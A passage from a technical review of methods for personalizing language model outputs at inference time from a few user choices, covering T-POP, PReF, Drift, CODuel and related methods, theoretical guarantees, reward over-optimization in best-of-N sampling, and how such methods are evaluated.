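1. The user asks a question, and the software starts two empty responses.
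2. At each position, the software takes the 40 most probable next tokens for each response and pools them.
3. To the first response, it adds the token v with the highest π_base(v) + ω·r(prefix + v).
4. To the second response, it adds the token with the highest π_base(v) + ω·r(prefix + v) + ω·ν·u(v), where u is an uncertainty bonus.
5. When both responses are complete, after at most 128 tokens, the user picks one.
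6. The software refits r to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large network weights.

The published settings are ω = 1 and ν = 0.5. The refitting can run in the background while the user continues. When the user no longer wants to choose, the software freezes r and generates only the first response.

The bonus u comes from the gradient of r, which lists how much the score would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. For each candidate token, the software subtracts the gradient for the first response from the gradient for the second to get a difference g. The bonus is √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where the matrix V accumulates the differences from earlier comparisons. The bonus is larger when earlier choices haven't tested the weights that separate the two responses. After ten choices between long and short answers, for example, a token that makes the second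 response chattier could get a larger bonus than one that makes it longer.

The bonus clearly helped in one test with Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for concise answers. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with the bonus and 0.51 when the second response was a random sample from the base model.

The score in step 3 adds the reward to a token's probability, whereas the KL-penalised formula adds it to the log-probability. Before the reward is added, a token with probability 0.3 is ahead of one with probability 0.001 by only about 0.3 in T-POP's score, but by 5.7 in log-probability. T-POP therefore depends on its shortlist to exclude unlikely tokens. When Qu and colleagues lengthened the shortlist from 40 tokens to 80, T-POP's evaluation score fell from 0.656 to 0.633.

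A more serious weakness, which ARGS shares, is that steps 3 and 4 use r to score unfinished responses, but step 6 fits it only to complete ones. The loss doesn't determine what r should be for a prefix. Ideally it would be the long-run value, but in practice the network extrapolates from finished texts. Suppose it has learned that this user likes short texts. At any position, all the candidate tokens produce prefixes of the same length, so this preference can't distinguish them unless one is the end marker. Otherwise, the network can help only because short answers also use different words from long ones.

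### T-POP's results

Qu and colleagues used Amulet's four question sets, its four main preferences and three of its models, and scored the responses with the same reward model that Amulet used. GPT-4o simulated the user. It received the preference as a sentence, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible", and picked the response that fit it better. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the personal-preference questions when the user preferred concise answers.

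| Method | Choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 0 | 0.39 |
| Preference prompt | 0 | 0.44 |
| Linear Alignment | 0 | 0.53 |
| Amulet | 0 | 0.67 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP | 20 | 0.64 |
| T-POP | 100 | 0.66 |

With five choices, the method already outperforms Linear Alignment, and most of its gain comes within ten. In two tests of concise answers, scores peaked at 40 to 60 choices, then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to over-fitting. To make 40 choices, a user has to read 80 answers, or roughly 7,000 words if they all reach the length limit. Amulet does as well on these tests with one sentence from the user, so a user who can state the preference directly, for example as "Be concise", is better off doing so.

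T-POP has a much larger advantage with the other two models. Each cell gives Amulet's average score over the four question sets, then T-POP's.

| Model | Creative | Verbose | Concise | Uplifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.51 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.53 |

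Qu and colleagues report that T-POP improves on Amulet by 14.7% on average, with nearly all of the gain coming from Mistral and Qwen2. This is probably because T-POP learns from the user's choices and doesn't depend on how well the model responds to the preference prompt. Qwen2 responded poorly to that prompt when it had to be verbose.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, and the gap was smaller. T-POP beat the model's ordinary answers in 94.2% of comparisons, compared with 89.5% for Amulet and 88.6% for the preference prompt alone.

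Qu and colleagues tested how T-POP copes with careless users by reversing some of GPT-4o's choices at random, and one result is hard to explain. The score was 0.656 with no reversals and 0.451 with an untrained reward network. Reversing 49 of the 100 choices removes almost all information about what the user wants, yet the score was still 0.610. With 89 reversed, the network should have learned to prefer long-winded answers, but the score was 0.493, still better than with no training. Either the choices were not reversed as described, or much of T-POP's gain on this task comes from something other than the user's preference.

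T-POP is also slower than Amulet, at 0.18 seconds per token against 0.09.

### A user as a short list of weights

T-POP learns about each user from scratch, although people's tastes overlap. Many users care about length, formality and technical detail, and differ mainly in how much they care and in which direction. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build on this with a method called PReF. It writes a user's reward for a response y to a prompt s₀ as a weighted sum:

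r(s₀, y) = λ₁·φ₁(s₀, y) + λ₂·φ₂(s₀, y) + … + λ_J·φ_J(s₀, y)

All users share the components φ, which a neural network learns in advance from many users' choices. Only the weights λ differ between users, so a new user's choices have to determine a handful of numbers instead of a whole network. In tests with 40 choices per user, using more than six components brought little further improvement. Training doesn't specify what the components should mean. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

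Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and we know nothing about a new user, so both weights start at 0. PReF finds the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights. In this example, the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights.

1. The software shows a short answer with features (1, 0) and a long one with features (−1, 0). The user picks the short one. The difference in reward is 2λ₁, so the software minimises −log σ(2λ₁) + ½λ₁² + ½λ₂². The best weights are 0.52 for brevity and 0 for warmth.
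2. It then shows a warm answer, (0, 1), and a matter-of-fact one, (0, −1). The user picks the matter-of-fact one, and the weight on warmth becomes −0.52.

We can now predict a choice the user has never faced, between a short matter-of-fact answer, (1, −1), and a long warm one, (−1, 1).

| | Brevity weight | Warmth weight | Chance of picking the short matter-of-fact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0 | 0 | 50% |
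| After the first | 0.52 | 0 | 74% |
| After the second | 0.52 | −0.52 | 89% |

A second question about length would have left the warmth weight at 0. PReF avoids such questions by computing the uncertainty of each possible pair of answers and choosing the pair with the highest. If z is the difference between the features of the two answers, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). H starts as the identity matrix and grows with each comparison in the directions tested. Length and tone questions both start with an uncertainty of 2. After the first choice, the uncertainty falls to 1.5 for another length question and stays at 2 for a tone question, so PReF selects a tone question. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

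Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, go further and treat every choice as free of error. In the example, the first choice would rule out every user with a negative weight on brevity, and the second every user with a positive weight on warmth, leaving a quarter of the possible directions. Their method, UserAlign, chooses from a fixed pool, usually of 20 responses. It shows the user the response that currently looks best and the response that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. It stops when no remaining weights allow a large improvement. This needs few questions, but one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true weights. If no weights fit all the choices, the algorithm uses its best estimate and stops asking.

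PReF also offers some evidence that people's choices can reveal more than their own descriptions of what they want. In the PRISM dataset, participants had written instructions for how a chatbot should treat them. Responses that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones in 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF's responses won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, language models playing the participants made the choices and judged the responses, so the test doesn't establish what the participants themselves would have preferred.

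Learning the components also required simulated users, because it needs several people's judgments of the same pair of responses, and few datasets include these.

### Naming the components in advance

Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs no data from other users because its components are the log-ratio signals of 41 named attributes. Each signal comes from a preference prompt like "You are an emotional AI assistant". Drift works as follows:

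1. For each attribute, compute the total signal of every response the user chose and every one the user rejected.
2. Add up the chosen-minus-rejected differences for each attribute.
3. Scale the list of sums so that its length is 1. These are the user's weights.
4. Keep the attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. Kim and colleagues kept seven.
5. At each token, multiply each remaining attribute's signal by its weight, add the results together, divide by β and add this to the model's logits.

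The last step applies the amplification described earlier to several signals at once, with weights learned from the user's choices. To save time, a model with one or two billion parameters computes the signals for a larger model, which must use the same vocabulary.

The weights are easy to interpret. One PRISM participant said they used language models only for learning languages. Before scaling, this person's choices gave "concise" 1.46, "old-fashioned" −1.19, "exclamatory" −1.10 and "proverb" −1.09. The negative values need some caution, because He and colleagues found that steering away from a statement doesn't produce its opposite. The scaling in step 3 is also questionable, because it gives the weights the same overall size after one choice as after a hundred, so Drift steers just as strongly when it has almost no evidence. PReF's penalty keeps the weights small until the choices justify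 larger ones.

Drift predicted simulated users' choices better after 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did after 500. Kim and colleagues also tested it on real people, six PRISM participants. Given 40 choices from each participant, Drift predicted their other choices clearly better than ordinary reward models, which did hardly better than chance. For one participant, Drift was right about 70% of the time after 50 choices. But the participants never judged answers that Drift had steered.

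### Learning from one user for the next

PReF needs a dataset before its first user, whereas Puech and colleagues start with no preference data and learn from users as they arrive. In their experiment, 350 simulated students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the software picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous prover or a patient coach, and the student chooses between an answer in each style.

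CODuel gives each student seven weights. Six measure how much the student generally likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's assessment of which style suits the question. After each session, CODuel updates its estimate of how these weights vary across students. It uses that estimate as the starting point for a new student, then adjusts the student's weights after each choice. Compared with learning about each student separately, CODuel's excess regret (the regret beyond the unavoidable amount from always showing a second-best answer) was 14% to 16% lower for the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% lower for the last quarter.

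Other people's data can also be misleading, so CODuel uses it only while doing so has predicted earlier students' choices better than separate learning would have. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, excess regret was 13% higher than with separate learning when this check was removed. Using other people's data caused no measurable harm when the check was in place.

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, share evidence between one user's questions rather than between users. Their method, ID-TAP, selects from 400 descriptions of how the assistant should behave, all based on the user's history. Each round compares a champion, the description with the highest estimated value, with a challenger. The challenger is the one with the smallest value of

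(estimated shortfall from the champion)² / (expected information from the comparison)

A challenger that falls short by 0.1 and offers 0.02 units of information scores 0.5. One that falls short by 0.3 but offers 0.3 units scores 0.3, so ID-TAP picks it for its lower score despite the larger shortfall. ID-TAP also uses results from similar earlier questions as a starting point for each new one. It overtook the other methods after about four choices per question, but the main results use ten. Asking the user to make that many choices is more suitable for a document they care about than for a quick question about a car battery.

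CODuel and ID-TAP select prompts instead of editing token probabilities, so they also work with hosted models.

### What a few choices achieve

| Method | Choices per user | Result | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 15 | Beat GPT-4o's ordinary answers in 67% of comparisons | 28 volunteers |
| PReF | 5, 10 or 20 | Beat unpersonalised answers in 77%, 83% or 85% | Simulated |
| Drift | 100 | Beat unsteered answers in 61% to 63% | Simulated |
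| CODuel | 24, one per question | Removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret of random pairs; 27% to 30% without other students' data | Simulated |
| ID-TAP | 10 per question | Beat ordinary answers in 83.6%; the best rival managed 79.3% | Simulated |

These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first row is the most valuable because real people chose between new answers without knowing which was personalised. Only 28 people took part, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 77%. Their result is also well below those from simulated users, though it was measured against a stronger baseline model. Simulated users apply a short written description more consistently than most people apply their tastes.

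Careful selection of pairs helped T-POP and PReF a lot, but made little difference when the options were a fixed list of styles. CODuel can accept a worse pair now if the user's choice is expected to improve later pairs, but this lowered excess regret by only 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. Replacing ID-TAP's challenger with a random one lowered its scores by 0.005 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. With six styles to choose from, the two most promising may already differ enough for the user's choice between them to be informative.

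Personalisation doesn't always require weights fitted to the individual. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* presents a small ranking network that needs neither such weights nor the user's choices. It predicts how closely a candidate answer's wording will match what the user would write, using the language model's internal representations of the question, the user's written history and the candidate. The paper compares this network with PReF, with *LoRe* (2025), which also builds rewards from shared components, and with other personalised reward models. Each method selected the best of 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. The ranking network scored higher than PReF and LoRe on all three datasets, although those two methods had comparisons based on up to eight of each user's past interactions.

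The paper then replaced each user's fitted weights with another user's. The average score of every trained method changed by at most 0.0008, while scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.27, so each user's own weights had contributed almost nothing. The paper attributes this to the language model having the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote the 64 candidates, which meant they were all already personalised. The comparisons also came from word overlap rather than people's choices, which may leave little for a model of tastes to learn. Asking for choices is therefore most likely to help with new users, who have no history to put in the prompt and can't say what they want.

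## What can be guaranteed when the reward is unknown

Experiments show how well a method worked for the users it was tested on. A proof can also cover untested users, but it has to assume something about the unobserved reward. Some proofs assume the reward belongs to a known class of functions, and others assume the software already has a proxy for it that is accurate on average.

### Which rewards can software learn?

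Hanneke and colleagues start without a reward model. In their theory, the true reward is always 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class of functions. A procedure learns from prompts that each come with k responses from the language model, marked as acceptable or not, and then must pick one of k fresh responses to a new prompt. A class is learnable if, given enough data and enough responses per prompt, some procedure almost always keeps the chance of picking an unacceptable response below any chosen ε, whichever reward in the class is the true one.

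The software can't pick a good response unless the model has written one, so the theory also assumes that the model gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ for every prompt. All k candidates are then bad with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−γk). To bring this down to ε, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/γ)·log(1/ε)

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is 5 × 4.61 = 23.03, so 24 candidates are enough. The bound is slightly loose, since 0.8²¹ is below 0.01 and 21 candidates would therefore be enough. If the model satisfies the user only once in 100 tries, the bound rises to 461 candidates.

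Having a good response among the candidates is only half of the problem. Whether software can learn to recognise it depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension of the class. Take two prompts, with a short and a long answer to each, and suppose that the class contains these four rewards:

| Reward | Battery, short | Battery, long | Mortgage, short | Mortgage, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
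| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every combination of winners appears in some row, so the class "shatters" these two pairs of answers. If a user accepts only the short battery answer, we still don't know which mortgage answer they would accept. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs that the class shatters, so here it is 2. A class with only r₁ and r₄ has dimension 1, and for that class one mark on a battery answer is enough to determine which mortgage answer the user would accept.

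The theorem is that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any amount of training data there is a shattered set so large that new candidates usually come from pairs that are not in the data, so the software can only guess and will often be wrong.

Choosing well can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose a user accepts any answer up to some length, and the limit varies from prompt to prompt without pattern. No amount of data reveals the limit for a new prompt, so an accept-or-reject function fitted in advance will often be wrong. But if at least one candidate is acceptable, the shortest candidate is acceptable. This class of rewards has an alignment dimension of 0, and the software needs no training data for it. Hanneke and colleagues use a more abstract version of this example to show that learning a binary reward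 and then optimising it can fail on a learnable class. They leave open whether learning a graded reward first would always work.

Their own procedure learns to compare responses instead:

1. Pick two responses at random from each training prompt, and keep the pair if exactly one of them is acceptable.
2. Train a comparator on these pairs to predict which response is the acceptable one.
3. For a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates and give the winner of each comparison a point.
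4. Return the candidate with the most points.

Suppose that 5 of 24 candidates are acceptable and the comparator is right about every pair of one acceptable and one bad response. Each acceptable response beats all 19 bad ones, so it has at least 19 points. A bad response can beat only the other 18 bad ones, so it has at most 18 points. The winner is therefore acceptable, however the comparator judges pairs of two acceptable or two bad responses.

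The finite amount of data in the theorem can still be large. The full theorem divides ε between the two ways of failing, which raises the number of candidates in the example from 24 to 27. These make 351 pairs, and the proof requires a comparator that errs on at most one random pair in 70,000. The sufficient number of training prompts grows as k²/ε, or about 73,000 for each unit of dimension before constants and logarithms. The smallest sufficient number is an open question and could be far lower, but this theorem gives no guarantee for a user who makes forty choices.

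The theorem also leaves out much of the test-time problem. It doesn't cover graded rewards, which "Be concise" seems to need, and Hanneke and colleagues describe learning from preferences between responses as a harder extension. It also assumes that the true reward stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to a user who changes their mind between training and use. The software picks among finished responses, so the result justifies a form of best-of-N but not methods that steer tokens.

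### Learning to choose tokens from one score at the end

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) study token-by-token choice in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*. In each round, a user sends a prompt, and the software picks tokens one at a time and cannot take any back. The software observes the user's utility, with random noise, only after the response is complete. Its regret is the utility it loses over T rounds compared with always giving the best response.

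Without further assumptions, no useful guarantee is possible. With n tokens and responses up to L tokens long, there are about nᴸ possible responses, and the utility of one may reveal nothing about the others. Even if utility is a linear function of known features of the response, a bad first token can rule out every good response, with no sign of the mistake until the response is complete. Shin and colleagues show that, in the worst case, regret then grows in proportion to T and the software never improves.

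They avoid this with an assumption called "diminishing distance with more commons" (DDMC). For any two prefixes y and z of the same length, and any token a added to both,

| u(y + a) − u(z + a) | ≤ | u(y) − u(z) |

where u is the user's utility for the prompt. If two prefixes have utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, adding the same token to both must leave them at most 0.2 apart. An early mistake can therefore never become more costly if the software continues with the tokens that the best response would have used.

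Shin and colleagues call this natural because two texts with the same ending should give the user a similar experience, but exceptions are easy to find. "Connect the red cable" and "Connect the black cable" are about equally useful as openings to advice on jump leads, but when "first" is added to both, only one is correct. The earlier choice between a full stop and a comma is another exception, because the words that completed the explanation after the comma would have made no sense after the full stop.

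The evidence for this assumption comes from measuring distances between a model's internal representations of pairs of answers. On average, the distance shrank as the answers shared more tokens at the end. But the assumption has to hold for every pair, and the measurements used a fixed formula rather than any user's preferences. A weaker version requires the gap to shrink only after k shared tokens. The software then has to consider every combination of the next k tokens, or 3,375 for k = 3 even with a shortlist of 15 tokens.

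Their main algorithm assumes DDMC and a linear utility, u = ⟨θ, e⟩, where e is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is the user's unknown list of weights. It keeps a set of plausible values for θ and picks each token by the highest utility that any of them allows. After the user's score arrives, it narrows the set. Under some further technical conditions, its regret is at most of order

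c·L·√(d·T·log T)

where c limits how much larger the numbers for an unfinished response can be than those for the finished one. The loss per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve it.

For one person, the bound is very loose. Shin and colleagues simulated 30-token responses and used representations of 4,096 numbers from Llama-3-8B. With these values and c = 1, the bound on the loss per round is 30·√4096/√T, or 1,920/√T, before constants and the logarithm. Utilities can't exceed 1 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative until about 3.7 million rounds. In the simulation, which had an artificial user, the algorithm learned much faster than the bound guarantees.

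Qu and colleagues cite the result in support of T-POP, on the condition that DDMC holds, but they give no reason to think that a user's tastes satisfy it. T-POP also differs from the theorem's setting because its neural reward is not linear in known features and the user makes a choice instead of giving a score. Qu and colleagues cite a second theorem, on neural dueling bandits, that covers neural rewards and choices between two options, but it is about picking whole options, not building them from tokens. Each theorem covers a part of T-POP that the other leaves out, but even together they don't guarantee anything for the whole method.

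### Why a better search can give a worse answer

T-POP's scores peaked when the learned reward had a weight of 1 and fell at weights of 2 and 5. Amulet's scores fell after too many rounds. Over-optimisation like this can occur whenever the proxy has some errors, even if the software has no bugs.

Suppose a scorer correctly gives 0.5 to every ordinary response, but gives 1 to the one response in 1,000 that is worth 0. Its mean squared error (MSE) is only 0.001, so it would look very accurate in a test. But best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever it samples one, because that response gets the highest score. This happens 1% of the time with n = 10, 63% with n = 1,000, and 99% with n = 5,000.

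Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much such errors must cost. Besides the MSE, which they average over the model's own responses, the cost depends on coverage:

C = E[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ], averaging over responses y from π*

Here π* is any good policy we would like to match. If π* always gives one response, and the model gives that response with probability 0.01, then C is 100. A large C means that the model rarely gives the good responses, so the scorer can be badly wrong about them without much effect on its average error.

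Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible in the problem, there are cases in which the method falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·MSE). More computation can't close this gap, because the method lacks the necessary information. With C = 100 and an MSE of 0.001, the gap in these cases is at least about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For best-of-N, their upper bound on the shortfall is roughly C/N + √(N·MSE), leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term is the cost of having too few candidates, and the second is the cost of the scorer's errors. With C = 10 and an MSE of 0.0001, the terms are:

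| N | Too few candidates | Scorer errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues also prove that in some problems best-of-N gets worse at about the rate given by the second term, and that in others no choice of N reaches the best possible result.

Best-of-N does better when no single response is much more likely under π* than under the model. Binary rewards are the most favorable case. If π* keeps only the acceptable responses, in the model's proportions, each becomes 1/γ times as likely. Best-of-N is then close to the best possible when N is about 1/γ times a logarithm, which has the same form as the number of candidates in Hanneke and colleagues' result. There is no such guarantee for a graded preference for style.

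Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of computation from the strength of the push. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which punishes large increases in probability more severely. The solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max( 0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β )

where r̂ is the proxy reward and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software estimates λ from N sampled responses, then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier and returns the first one it accepts. The proxy enters this formula linearly and not as an exponent. In the example of the faulty scorer, with β = 0.1, the worthless responses go from 0.1% of the total to 0.6%. The KL formula at β = 0.1 would raise them to 13%. (The two penalties don't use β on the same scale, so this illustrates the shape of the formulas more than it ranks them.)

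With β = √(MSE/C), the method's shortfall is at most a constant times √(C·MSE), which matches the lower bound. This guarantee continues to hold as N increases, so there is no danger of sampling too much. But neither MSE nor C is known when the reward is hidden, so someone still has to decide how far to trust the proxy when choosing β.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism outperformed best-of-8,192 mainly when the reward model was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the tasks having only right and wrong answers.

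### Sampling instead of searching

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) gives a different explanation of what goes wrong with best-of-N. It shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N's output roughly follows the KL-penalised formula with a β that depends on N. If the rewards of the model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, this β is about 0.62 for N = 16, 0.32 for N = 1,024 and 0.21 for N = 1,000,000. Drawing more samples therefore lowers β, which means trusting the proxy more, perhaps unintentionally.

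Their method, QAlign, keeps β fixed and spends the extra computation on getting closer to the distribution π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose Z nobody can compute:

1. Let the model write a response.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep everything before that position, and let the model write a new ending.
3. Move to the new response with probability min( 1, exp( (r_new − r_old)/β )·(old length/new length) ). Otherwise stay with the old one.
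4. Repeat from step 2.

At β = 0.5, if a new ending of the same length lowers the reward from 2 to 1.5, QAlign accepts it 37% of the time. The length ratio corrects for longer responses having more positions to pick from. The model's probabilities cancel out of step 3 because the model that proposes the new ending is also the reference. QAlign can therefore work with a hosted model whose probabilities are unavailable, as long as the model can continue a given text. Faria and Smith tested only open models.

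If the question has a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote among the responses it has visited. For open-ended text, it picks the response that shares the most words with the others. Because neither method picks the highest-scoring response, a rare response with a mistakenly high score is unlikely to be chosen.

Faria and Smith compared the methods on five benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 1,024 responses per question. The first four rows use the same model, and the last uses a version that its developers trained further with DPO.

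| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5 |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 67.1 |
| DPO-trained model with majority vote | 65.6 |

A plain vote without any reward model beats best-of-N by 8.8 points, so voting could account for much of QAlign's lead over best-of-N. QAlign's 4.8-point lead over the plain vote is better evidence that sampling makes good use of an imperfect reward. With a reward model trained specially for school mathematics, best-of-N was initially ahead of QAlign, but then best-of-N's errors began to rise. All five benchmarks have answers that software can check, and none measures one person's taste.

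QAlign is guaranteed only to converge to the KL-penalised distribution for the proxy. With the faulty scorer at β = 0.1, the worthless responses would therefore settle at 13% instead of rising toward 100%. Convergence may also be slow, because the algorithm can replace a bad opening only when it picks an early position to rewrite from. For a 200-token response, it rewrites from the first token about once in 200 steps. Huang and colleagues also object to the target distribution, citing a proof that it can miss the smallest achievable shortfall whatever the value of β.

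### Giving the decoder a different reward

The results so far concern how to use a given proxy. Wang and colleagues' example of a left-leaning model showed that a KL-penalised decoder can serve a user badly even with the user's true reward. They ask which reward the decoder should get instead, and treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The first player chooses a reward between 0 and a cap B, aiming to maximise the user's average utility after the decoder applies the KL-penalised formula to that reward.

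The best choice gives the full cap to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The theorem also requires the threshold to equal the average utility the user ends up with. For example, we can find the threshold for the words "significantly", "can" and "reduce", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If B is 3 and β is 1, a word above the threshold has its weight multiplied by e³, or about 20.

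- If only "reduce" gets the cap, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 2.01, and the average utility is 1.48. This is consistent, because only "reduce" has a utility above 1.48.
- If "can" gets it too, the average utility is 1.16. This is not consistent, because the utility of "can" is only 1.

So the threshold is 1.48. Stretching the true utilities to 0, 1.5 and 3, so that they fill the same range, gives an average of only 1.36.

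The threshold reward is best only when the cap is the real constraint. It moves the distribution a KL divergence of 1.00 from the model's own. Giving the decoder the true utilities and lowering β to 0.52 produces the same divergence, but the average utility is 1.56. No reward can do better at that divergence, because the KL-penalised formula maximises average utility for a given divergence. The better argument for the threshold in practice is that it adapts to each prompt. It changes the distribution more where the model's usual outputs conflict with the user's wishes, which a single β can't do.

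The software scores a sample of the model's responses and searches for the threshold that satisfies the condition. Wang and colleagues replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, because a tiny change in score near the threshold could otherwise switch the reward from 0 to B. For ARGS, which scores each candidate token with a reward model, the adjustment raised the average reward in all four test settings, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 in one and from 2.97 to 3.29 in another. Averaged over ARGS and Controlled Decoding, GPT-4 rated the adjusted answers better than or tied with the unadjusted ones in about 67% of comparisons, so the win rate without ties would be lower.

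The analysis assumes that the first player knows the user's utility. With a proxy, a small error near a sharp threshold can put a response on the wrong side and change its odds by a factor of 20. Capping the reward gives one guarantee that holds even if the proxy is wrong. If every reward is between 0 and B, the KL-penalised formula can't make any response more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before. With B = 3 and β = 1, a worthless response with a probability of 0.001 can't rise above about 0.02, however much the proxy overrates it. This holds when the software applies the formula once to whole responses. If it applies the same cap to every token, the factor of 20 can multiply at each step, and after a few dozen tokens the limit is too loose to constrain the response's probability.

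## How success is measured when the reward cannot be seen

The guarantees for best-of-N and similar methods depend on how far the proxy is from the user's real reward, which nobody can measure directly. Experiments have the same problem, so researchers have to judge whether a method served the user by scoring its answers with another proxy, such as a second model's rating, a simulated user's choice or a stranger's opinion.

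### Reward-model scores

Zhang and colleagues scored Amulet's answers with ArmoRM, a general reward model, because, they say, data for training a reward model on open-ended preferences is hard to find. Qu and colleagues later used ArmoRM to score T-POP's answers.

Scoring answers with ArmoRM takes little effort and is repeatable. Amulet's main comparison covered 6,440 questions, four models, four preferences and five methods, or about 515,000 scores. Collecting that many from people would have been impractical. ArmoRM also had no part in writing the answers it scored.

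It is harder to tell how much a difference in score matters to a reader. Adding the request for concision to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's ArmoRM score on the personal-preference questions only from 0.39 to 0.44, but GPT-4o preferred the answers written with that request to the ordinary ones in more than 96% of comparisons. A small change in ArmoRM score can be obvious to a judge, and a large one may also be hard to notice.

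General reward models also often fail to predict what an individual wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions whose askers had particular requirements. One answer in each pair meets the requirements and the other deliberately avoids them. Reward models had to pick the better answer without seeing anything about the user, so the test measures how well general taste predicts personal taste. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Conventional reward models, which output a single score, were right between 48.5% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and topic. The best result was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash.

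These figures may be too high. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the answers, which could have helped it tell them apart. Human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general quality (4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers), so a model could sometimes pick correctly for reasons unrelated to the user. But Ma and colleagues didn't test ArmoRM, and recognising a concise answer is easier than guessing an unstated requirement. ArmoRM's scores are therefore reasonable evidence that Amulet follows its instruction more closely, but weak evidence that any particular person would be happier with the result.

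### Language models as judges

Unlike a general reward model, a language model judge can take account of any preference that someone can describe, but its verdict depends on how the researchers word the task. In the Amulet tests, GPT-4o had to choose the answer that better fit the preference without unnecessary details, an odd condition when the preference was for verbose answers. The instructions also asked for the ranking "that the majority of humans would give". A judge that followed this instruction perfectly would have reported majority opinion, although the method is meant to serve one user.

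The result also depends on the judge. Qu and colleagues asked three models to compare steered answers with Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary answers when the preference was for concision. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Judge | Preference prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
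| Qwen3-235B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 91.2 | 90.9 |

The elaborate methods score more than 20 points higher than a one-sentence request when DeepSeek-V3.2 is the judge, but barely higher when GPT-4o is. (Another table in the paper swaps GPT-4o's figures for the preference prompt and beam search, so the first column may belong to beam search. The other column gives 75.9% for DeepSeek and 72.4% for Qwen3, so the pattern would be similar.) All these percentages are high partly because the opponent was weak, since the model wrote its ordinary answers without being told that anyone wanted them short.

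Judge models agree well with people who work from the same written description of a user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer-science graduate students read user profiles and compared pairs of answers on the users' behalf. The judge model matched their majority vote in 90% of 419 comparisons. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.87 between GPT-4.1 and two annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. None of these annotators was the user, so the results show that a model can apply a description much as an outsider would, but not whether the description captures what the user wants.

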